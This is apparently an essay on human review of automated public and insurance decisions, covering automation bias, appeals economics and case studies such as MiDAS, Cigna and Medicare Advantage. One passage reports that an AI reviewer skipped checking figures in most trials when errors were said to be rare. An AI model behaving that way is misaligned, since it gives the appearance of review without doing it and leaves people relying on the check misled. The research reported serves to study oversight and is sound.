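MiDAS also provides a rough comparison with human involvement. Where people worked with the system, about 44% of fraud findings were false, according to Psyche. That is around half the automated rate, which favours a human check. But it is still a very poor result, and the cases were not assigned at random, so the staff may have had easier ones.

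The right to appeal did little for many of these claimants. The agency sent questions and notices to online accounts that people had often stopped using once their benefits ended, and the appeal deadline passed before they knew they had been accused. Some first found out when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and finished reviewing the old cases in 2017. The state then issued refunds, but some people had already filed for bankruptcy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, nine years after the system began.

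People can appeal a decision only if they know about it and have the means to fight it. In Michigan, a human check before decisions took effect would have mattered most for the people who never opened the notice, because they had no other protection.

### Whether dignity requires a human first

Some people think a human should make serious decisions even if the result would be no more accurate. UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services* quotes Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, as saying that an individual facing machine systems "loses all dignity in being subjected to their control".

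*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* gives the fullest version of this view. Its hypothetical is a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they agree to let software read their social media accounts and end their benefits, without appeal, when it judges them fit for work. The chapter argues that this would offend the claimant's dignity even if she could apply again, because a human should make so grave a decision. It draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that whoever judges others should be open to the same kind of judgment, a principle they call role-reversibility. An official could one day lose a job and need benefits, but software cannot. Dignity is not among the three *Mathews* factors, and the chapter also argues that courts applying them have often ignored what hurried procedures do to a claimant's dignity.

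Huq thinks "dignity" is too vague to support a legal right without a fuller theory, and cites a survey that found American justices using the word in five senses. He also disputes the assumption that people keep more of their dignity in front of a human. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who spends a few minutes on her case and may dislike her, and an impersonal machine could be easier to bear. Many people find courts and welfare offices as baffling as any algorithm, and he suspects that the wish for a human may fade as later generations grow used to machines.

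The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions instead. He gives the example of eBay, where customers who use the automated dispute system are apparently more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. This is suggestive, but a dispute over a parcel is very different from losing a disability benefit, and eBay's customers can shop elsewhere.

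Huq's point that officials can humiliate people is a good reply to anyone who thinks a human presence is enough. It has less force against role-reversibility, which concerns who may exercise power over citizens and does not depend on how they feel. Huq more or less concedes this when he says he has no complete answer to the view that the state's moral legitimacy depends on people taking part in decisions about them, though he does not find that view compelling.

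Even if role-reversibility is right, it doesn't obviously show that human review must come before a decision takes effect. A person who hears an appeal could one day need benefits, just like a person who approves the decision beforehand. The case for prior review also requires that living under a machine's decision until the appeal be an indignity in itself. That is plausible for someone who has lost a home or a livelihood, but hard to believe for someone whose library card has stopped working. The chapter makes an exception for trivial or routine cases, so the dignity argument depends on the stakes, much as the argument from interim harm does.

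Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, reaches a harsher verdict from within European law. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he examines the reasons for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. He told the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss* that having a human in the loop might be a good start but often won't work, since it does not necessarily protect people from bias or error. He would give people influence at other points, including when the system is designed and when they want to contest its decisions. Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which regulators and courts would enforce against the system as a whole.

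Both proposals could prevent more wrong decisions than having an official approve suspensions from a list. A better system would probably have spared most of HMRC's Northern Ireland claimants. But any system will still make some mistakes, and someone whose benefit has already stopped still has rent to pay, even if the system is well designed and they can contest the decision later. Respecting the Belfast parent would have required someone to ask how she got home from Spain and wait for her answer before stopping the payment.

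## How well humans catch errors when they check first

The case for prior review assumes that the person checking will notice when the software is wrong and do something about it. HMRC's pilot suggests this can happen, but the staff who ran its payroll check could see records that were not in the flight data. Many reviewers see only the software's answer and the data behind it, and they have a long queue of other cases.

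Reviewers can also overrule correct outputs, as Huq warned, so human review improves decisions only if the errors it removes would have done more harm than the errors it adds.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the software did not flag. An official who suspends a family's benefit because of a bad match makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are common where staff read only the cases that software selects. If a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50, nobody will notice a good applicant at number 200.

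Psychologists first studied deference to automation in cockpits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Deference can also change over time, as when judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

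Disagreeing with an AI usually takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In an office, the extra effort may be writing a justification or talking to a supervisor. An official may also worry that she will be blamed if she overrules a fraud flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, whereas if she accepts a wrong flag she can blame the software.

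People under cognitive load are especially likely to skip independent verification, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Skipping it can be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how rare for someone checking a draft with nine financial figures. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27, and a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time only if more than 27/600 of drafts, or 4.5%, contain an error. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked nothing in about three-quarters of trials when the stated error rate was 2%. Looking up one figure caught 32% of the defective drafts, looking up three caught 48%, and looking up all nine caught every one.

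The same arithmetic applies to people, although the experiment provides no direct evidence about them. In a benefits office, most of the harm from an uncaught error falls on the claimant. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore set the threshold too high and check too little.

Even a tireless and sceptical reviewer would miss some errors. An official who had only the Belfast parent's flight record would make the same mistake as the software. Neither more time with the record nor training about automation bias would prevent it.

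### Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) tested online whether people would rely on an algorithm's recommendations and how they would change them if allowed. When participants had to delegate the decision fully, 66% preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations first. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and made smaller changes when they did.

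One possible remedy is to make reviewers form a view before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), with two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials there see the tool's rating before they confirm or change it.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case, and its ratings fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other half gave their own judgment before they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed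 it.

| Share of participants who were accurate | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, own judgment with no rating on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong, answer when confirming or changing the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI right, own judgment accurate in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

When people saw the AI's rating before judging, a wrong rating nearly halved the share who judged that case correctly, while right ratings nearly doubled the share who got both of the other cases right. Judging first therefore protected people from the AI's mistakes but also kept them from benefiting when it was right.

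The middle row suggests that judging first is not enough. After reaching their own view, people saw the wrong rating, and only 43.2% then gave an accurate final answer. The remaining gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Results were better in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues review. Participants estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate.

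Of the 150 participants in the Spanish experiment, only 25 endorsed the AI's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right answer. The AI's mistake more often led people to hedge, and the other 67 chose "medium". Hedging can still do harm, because a benefit claimant whom an official moves from low to medium risk may wait weeks for her money.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with more clear-cut evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, and people who had seen the AI's rating gave 28.2. The effect was moderate, and the AI did not persuade most people that an obviously innocent defendant was guilty.

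These were laypeople with nothing at stake, and trained officials might do better. Officials using RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But the 3.2% covers all the ratings, including any low-risk ones that were right. A disagreement rate alone can't show whether staff are checking a good system carefully or a bad one carelessly, and neither can the 7,000 advance requests that DWP staff rejected after a model flagged them.

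### Newer studies of people checking AI

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find much the same weakness in hiring and professional work. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 occupations, with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured particular races. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *BiasLab* (2026) summarises the study as finding that participants with a biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

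The researchers simulated the recommendations, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of any particular model. It also shows a limit of case-by-case review. When two candidates are equally qualified, either choice is defensible. A recruiter can therefore approve a hundred reasonable recommendations without noticing that they all favour the same group, though an audit of all hundred could find the pattern.

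*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

Suppose benefits staff performed equally well on 1,000 proposed suspensions, of which 100 were wrong. They would stop 44 of the wrong ones and query 90 of the 900 right ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. The review could still be worthwhile if a query meant only a phone call, but it would be expensive if every query meant paying an ineligible claim for a year.

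In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers accepted 75% of an AI's findings that a product looked wrong in a video advertisement. Only 46% of the findings matched labels from people who had not seen the AI's output. If both figures apply to the same findings, at least 29 of every 75 accepted findings were wrong by those labels. This is further evidence that reviewers accept more than they should, although the sample is tiny, the stakes are low, and the AI may have found some real faults that the other labellers missed.

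### Four minutes per case in Los Angeles

The most encouraging recent experiment comes from a court where the existing human check works badly. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles check the creditor's paperwork before judgment, for as many as 30,000 such requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff spend about four minutes on each case. In that time they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

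The researchers sampled 92 requests for judgment, all of which the court had granted. Six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. No software made these decisions, so automation bias can't explain the errors. The court had too many cases for the time available. Debtors respond in only 6% of its debt collection cases, so in most of them nobody else was likely to point out a defect.

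In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students working alone rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. They also rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect, and they knew they were in a study, so the comparison with the court is rough. But it suggests that much of the court's problem was the lack of time and of a standard checklist.

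Other students had an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the relevant passage from the file. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students got the answer right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The overall gain was clear, but the evidence on the most serious defects is thin. Students with the assistant rejected nine of the eleven cases with such defects, and students without it rejected eight. Students with the assistant did much better on requests for too much money, catching 17 of 18, while those without it caught 11.

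Quoting the passage probably helped because it made the answer quick to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A student can confirm a payment date in seconds once someone has found the page, but an official who reads "high risk of fraud" has no such passage to check.

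Students working with the assistant were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have since been released. With a better model, the human might add less or even make the results worse.

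### The allegation of 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known figure on review time comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which identifies treatments billed without a diagnosis that Cigna's policies accept as a reason for them. According to internal records, one doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which Becker's also quoted in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

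Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica, which co-published the investigation, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services and sends doubtful claims to medical directors, who can approve a refusal after reviewing them. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to help decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

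Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let doctors sign off on refusals in batches without considering any patient individually. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he rejected Cigna's reading of its plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and all the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, whose cases, according to Cigna, PxDx had not assessed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations amount to a plausible legal claim, so Drozd made no finding about how long the doctors spent.

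The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 15 March 2027 as the deadline for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

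How long the doctors spent on each claim may matter less than what information they had. Cigna says they look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". It doesn't mention the patient's medical records. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for a man with persistent bone pain. A Cigna doctor who spent five minutes on the codes could confirm that they didn't match, but would need the man's medical records to learn why his own doctor had ordered the test.

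### Two arguments that the requirement backfires

Green concludes from the older research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies require. He argues that these policies also cause harm, because they treat a human's presence as enough to make a tool acceptable and so let agencies adopt faulty algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the output.

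This fits well with Sele and Chugunova's finding that people like an algorithm more when they can adjust it, and with HMRC's denial that it had automated any decisions. It is harder to show that an agency would have abandoned a bad system without this legal defence. Green's remedy does not depend on showing this. An agency would have to justify in writing using an algorithm for a given decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and could start only after public review and approval. He would not let governments rely on the algorithm alone.

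Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that where machines perform better, lawmakers are wrong to insist more firmly on a human as the stakes rise. If human intervention raises the error rate, it does the most harm where errors are most serious. She wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on accuracy, access, transparency and several other measures, and sometimes to mandate automation or prohibit human intervention. Aviation rules already allow aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot. Lobel approves of the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks.

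*Man and machine* (2026) reviews a 2018 study that compared bail judges with an algorithm. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. A simulation suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But the review also finds that human predictions sometimes match those of algorithms.

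Lobel's comparison can also favour humans. In Michigan, MiDAS's fraud findings were false about half as often when people were involved, so an agency that applied her test would have kept its staff. Her aviation examples also involve a machine with good instruments, whereas HMRC's system had no way to detect a drive from Dublin to Belfast.

Green and Lobel agree that lawmakers should not assume a human check works, and both ask for evidence. They differ mainly over what to do until there is some. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has justified it, while Lobel would give equal weight to the errors the existing human process makes in the meantime.

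### When a reviewer does help

A reviewer should usually record a judgment before seeing the software's. The Spanish experiments suggest that this first judgment also needs protection, because people who then see the software's answer tend to move away from a correct view. An agency could lock the first judgment and send any disagreement to a second official. This requires a full reading of every file, so it makes sense for serious adverse decisions but would be wasteful for routine approvals.

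The reviewer also needs information that the software lacks. This is probably the most important condition, because without such information even an independent reviewer may repeat the software's mistake. HMRC's payroll check met this condition. But an agency can often give the software access to the missing database too, which removes the reviewer's advantage. Facts that only the affected person can supply, such as how the Belfast parent got home, give the reviewer a more lasting advantage, which is another reason to give people notice and time to reply.

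Time and authority matter too, as the contrast between four minutes and ten in Los Angeles suggests. An official with the formal power to refuse a recommendation may rarely use it if refusing requires a long explanation and approving takes one click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight primarily a problem of organisational design rather than interface design. Managers can make refusing and approving take similar effort, and can stop setting targets that reviewers could meet only by agreeing with everything.

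An agency can test its reviewers with the method in *EduPanel*. It would mix cases with known errors and correct cases into the queue, then count how many of each the reviewers reject. It would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone. It would also have to include errors that only outside information could reveal, such as the suspension of a parent for moving abroad when the parent never did, because a reviewer who catches every arithmetic error may still miss these.

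## The argument for involving a human only on appeal

The affected person often knows the fact a reviewer needs, so an organisation could let software decide every case and have staff review only the decisions people object to. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose this arrangement for medicine, call it "human-on-appeal", and think it would also work in finance, commerce and criminal justice. They assume that most organisations want a human somewhere in the process, and ask only where to put one.

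### Six reasons to wait for an objection

The simplest reason is cost. The Social Security Administration spends about $170 to check one disability approval before it takes effect. At that price, checking 1,000 decisions costs $170,000. With review only on appeal, the total would be $51,000 if one person in ten appealed and each appeal took three times as much work as a check. The saving matters most where reviewers are scarce specialists, as they often are in hospitals.

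An appeal also brings in facts that staff would not find by checking every output, such as how the Belfast parent got home. Cohen and colleagues add that such facts can show developers which variables their model lacks.

Some facts are too rare for any model to include. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. Cohen and colleagues give a medical example in which an algorithm ranks patients for kidneys partly by their distance from the donor. Organs take unusually long to reach Hawaii, and a human hearing an appeal might decide that this justifies a different result. The example is slightly odd, because the people who run a transplant system already know that Hawaii is remote. A fact that affects every patient in a state belongs in the algorithm, where it would also help the patients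 who never appeal.

Appeals also give people a say, which may make them trust the process more. Suppose software examines a couple's embryos and finds none fit to implant. A young couple with money may accept this and start another round of treatment. An older woman with few eggs left may want an embryologist to look again, because accepting the result could mean never having a child. Letting patients choose seems sensible here, but it depends on the embryos still existing when she objects. If the clinic waits for the embryologist before discarding anything, this is real-time review on request. An appeal is much less help to a patient who was denied a kidney that has already gone to someone else.

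Cohen and colleagues also point out that humans can make the first decision worse, as Sele and Chugunova found when people adjusted an algorithm's recommendations. The same people may be no more reliable when they hear appeals, but they have one advantage there, because the appellant has given them a specific reason to doubt the output.

Their remaining reason is that a human on appeal can weigh moral considerations more carefully, so nobody has to "automate morality". This is harder to accept, because a rule that treats some patients unfairly does so whether or not they complain, and a reviewer who sees only complaints may never hear about most of those patients.

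Reviewing decisions only on appeal saves an organisation money because few people appeal, but it corrects only the errors that somebody appeals. It therefore works well only if the few who appeal include most of the people harmed by the software's errors.

### What appeals could borrow from the courts

Cohen and colleagues take several design choices from the American courts, starting with how far the reviewer should defer to the machine. Appeal judges decide some questions afresh and overturn the trial judge's answers to others only for a clear error, depending on which judge was better placed to answer. The trial judge, unlike the appeal judge, has watched the witnesses. By analogy, a reviewer might defer to software on whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, but decide afresh whether a model is unfair.

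The trouble with dividing questions this way is that many mistakes on the questions software handles best come from missing data. Whether the Belfast parent had returned to the UK was a purely factual question, but HMRC's records were the wrong place to look for the answer. It would be better for the reviewer's deference to the software to depend on what evidence the appellant brings. A reviewer who has only the data the software had should be slow to overrule it, but one who has a school letter that the software did not have should decide the case afresh.

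An organisation could also send all appeals about one algorithm to a specialised team, much as American patent appeals go to a single court. The team would learn the system's typical faults and could develop something like precedents, as research ethics boards do informally. If many hospitals use the same software, one outside body could hear all their appeals. Cohen and colleagues note that this might raise hospitals' legal liability and would require them to share patient data, so it may be more practical for each hospital to run its own appeals using a common template.

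Pooling appeals can reveal faults that no single case shows, much as an audit can. One American algorithm used patients' past health costs to estimate how much care they needed. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. Unlike an audit, though, pooled appeals cover only people who complained. A patient who is never offered extra help has little reason to think there is anything to appeal.

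Finally, someone has to decide how easy it should be to appeal, because the savings disappear if everyone does. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers could choose which appeals to hear, as the US Supreme Court mostly does, or that organisations could charge a flat fee, penalise frivolous appeals or make the loser pay. If there is a risk that only well-off or sophisticated people will appeal, they suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or even paying those who win. They think the choice depends partly on whether people can judge the merits of their own cases. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving a human.

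### Why the people who were wronged might come forward

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic reason to expect that they would. A person who loses a case often has information about whether the decision was a mistake. If losers can start appeals, the legal system can use that information and reconsider only some of its cases. This can reduce mistakes more cheaply than improving every trial. It also explains why legal systems let losers start appeals instead of having the higher court pick cases. For an agency that uses software, having a human check every decision is the equivalent of improving every trial.

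Suppose an agency stops 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Winning an appeal is worth £200 to a claimant, and appealing takes time and trouble that she values at £50. The appeal officer restores 80% of the wrongly stopped payments that are appealed and, by mistake, 10% of the others. A wronged claimant can expect to gain £160 (80% of £200) by appealing, well above the £50. A claimant whose payment was rightly stopped can expect only £20, so only the wronged claimants have reason to appeal. If they all do, the officer reads 100 files instead of 1,000 and corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes.

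The result depends on each claimant knowing about the decision, having a fair idea of whether it was wrong, and being able to afford an appeal. A wronged claimant who cannot tell why her payment stopped might put her chances at 20%, so she expects to gain only £40 and does not appeal. Another understands the decision but does not appeal because she would lose £170 in pay by taking two days off work. Meanwhile, a claimant who was never entitled to the money but stands to gain £1,000 does appeal, because the officer sometimes makes mistakes and she can expect to gain £100 on average.

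Large stakes weaken the sorting because they make even a poor case worth appealing. The agency could raise the fee, but that would also deter wronged people with little money. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) favours fees in principle but thinks there are substantial obstacles to using them, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them correctly.

Edward Schwartz raised a more theoretical objection in *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge would infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it. But once judges do that, everyone has a reason to appeal, and appeals no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell's model avoids this problem because its judges consider only what happened at the trial. An agency could do the same by telling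 reviewers to decide on the evidence and give no weight to the appeal itself.

American courts don't sort nearly as well as the example. Shavell reports that about three-quarters of appeals fail. He suggests letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a short preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the case is worth hearing. In his illustration, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review reveals that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. With these figures, a case isn't worth considering if its initial chance of success is below about 23%. Between 23% and 69% it should start with the short review, and above 69% it should go straight to a full appeal, because the short review would nearly always lead to one anyway. The thresholds would be different for an insurer or a benefits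 agency, but the same reasoning applies to Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers might choose which appeals to hear. Such screening wastes time where most appeals succeed.

Appeals might also prevent mistakes. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that officials decide more carefully when they know that someone may appeal, and that this costs nothing when the threat alone is enough. The threat of appeal does not make software more careful, but its owner might improve it if reversals are expensive or embarrassing. However, an owner who saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody challenges has a reason to leave the software as it is.

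Many people fail the model's first condition. Michigan sent its fraud accusations to online accounts that claimants no longer opened. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) reports that 25 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, when states reviewed their rolls in 2023 and 2024. In 69% of cases the reason was procedural, such as an unanswered letter, so the state had not established that the person was ineligible. Short staffing seems to have been a bigger cause than automation. Whatever the cause, someone who learns at the pharmacy that she has no insurance did not make a considered choice against appealing.

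### What happened to 4.1 million refusals

The best figures on how often people appeal come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for those over 65. Patients often need the insurer's approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

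These figures are better evidence about appeals than about automation, because they don't show which refusals began with software. Insurers increasingly use AI to review requests, but their clinical staff are supposed to review them too.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on whether patients could enter a skilled nursing facility, usually to recover after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

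| Of every 1,000 refusals | All requests, 2024 | Skilled nursing, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 | 820 |
| Appealed, and the insurer upheld the refusal | 22 | 9 |
| Appealed, and the insurer overturned it | 93 | 171 |

An overturn rate covers only the refusals that people appealed, and they presumably appeal the ones they expect to win. These figures therefore don't show that insurers get 80% or 95% of all their refusals wrong. Even if every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the appeal figures alone would allow the share of all refusals that were wrong to be anywhere from about 9%, if the 885 that nobody appealed were all right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

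Finding the error rate requires examining a random sample of refusals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. An estimated 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. Patients who appealed that year won more than 80% of the time.

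The gap between 13% and 80% is good evidence for Shavell's basic idea, because the people who appealed seem to have been much more likely than other patients to have a strong case. Some of the gap may instead reflect new evidence, as Powell said of the reversals in *Mathews*. An appeal might, for example, have supplied a document missing from the original request. That also favours appeals, though a phone call before the refusal might have produced the document sooner.

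The same figures are much less favorable to relying on appeals alone. Patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so successful appeals reversed a little over 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected one of the 13% of refusals that were wrongful, about half of the wrongful refusals stood. The comparison is rough, since it compares one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them. But it suggests that most appeals can succeed while a large share of the errors go uncorrected.

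KFF's figures contain a further hint that many people with good cases don't appeal. The share of refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If only patients with the strongest cases had appealed at first, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen, but it stayed above 80% every year. Insurers' practices may also have changed over those years, so this is only suggestive.

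A low appeal rate doesn't always mean that people are accepting wrong decisions. At Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, patients appealed just 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. That could mean that Kaiser makes fewer mistakes. Centene refused an unusually large share of requests, 12.3%, and its patients won 95.5% of their appeals. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for that combination other than very poor paperwork.

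Newer figures don't include how many people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent refusals that patients appealed in 2025. That figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier 80.7% and excludes urgent requests, so the rate may not have fallen. The equivalent figure was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace.

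Part of the difference may arise because a Medicare Advantage case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal. The other two programmes have no such rule. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers read appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will see the ones they reject. Shavell predicted this effect, although here it improves how insurers handle appeals and evidently does less to improve their original decisions.

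### What an appellant needs to know

According to the inspector general's 2022 review, wrongful refusals had two common causes. Some insurers applied requirements that Medicare's rules do not contain, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. To recognise either mistake, a patient would have to know Medicare's coverage rules or what was in the insurer's file, and a letter saying that her treatment was "not medically necessary" would not give her that information.

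European law gives people more means of challenging an automated decision, but using them can take years. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had given her no further information. The dispute was still going on in February 2025.

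The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result. The explanation is mainly meant to let them give their view and contest the decision, so it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. Austria could not exempt trade secrets as a general rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

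The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £5,000 more. She would then know what income to aim for, but not whether the bank was wrong to refuse her on her actual income. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time from showing that the last decision was wrong.

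An odd explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong either. Suppose the bank's software indicates that the applicant would have been more likely to get the loan if she had asked for a larger one. That seems backwards, so the model has probably made a mistake somewhere. But the mistake may be in how it assesses the larger loan, and its refusal of the smaller one may be correct. The paper shows that common explanation methods, even combined with sensible intuitions like hers, can reveal errors in cases similar to the person's own but not in the person's own case.

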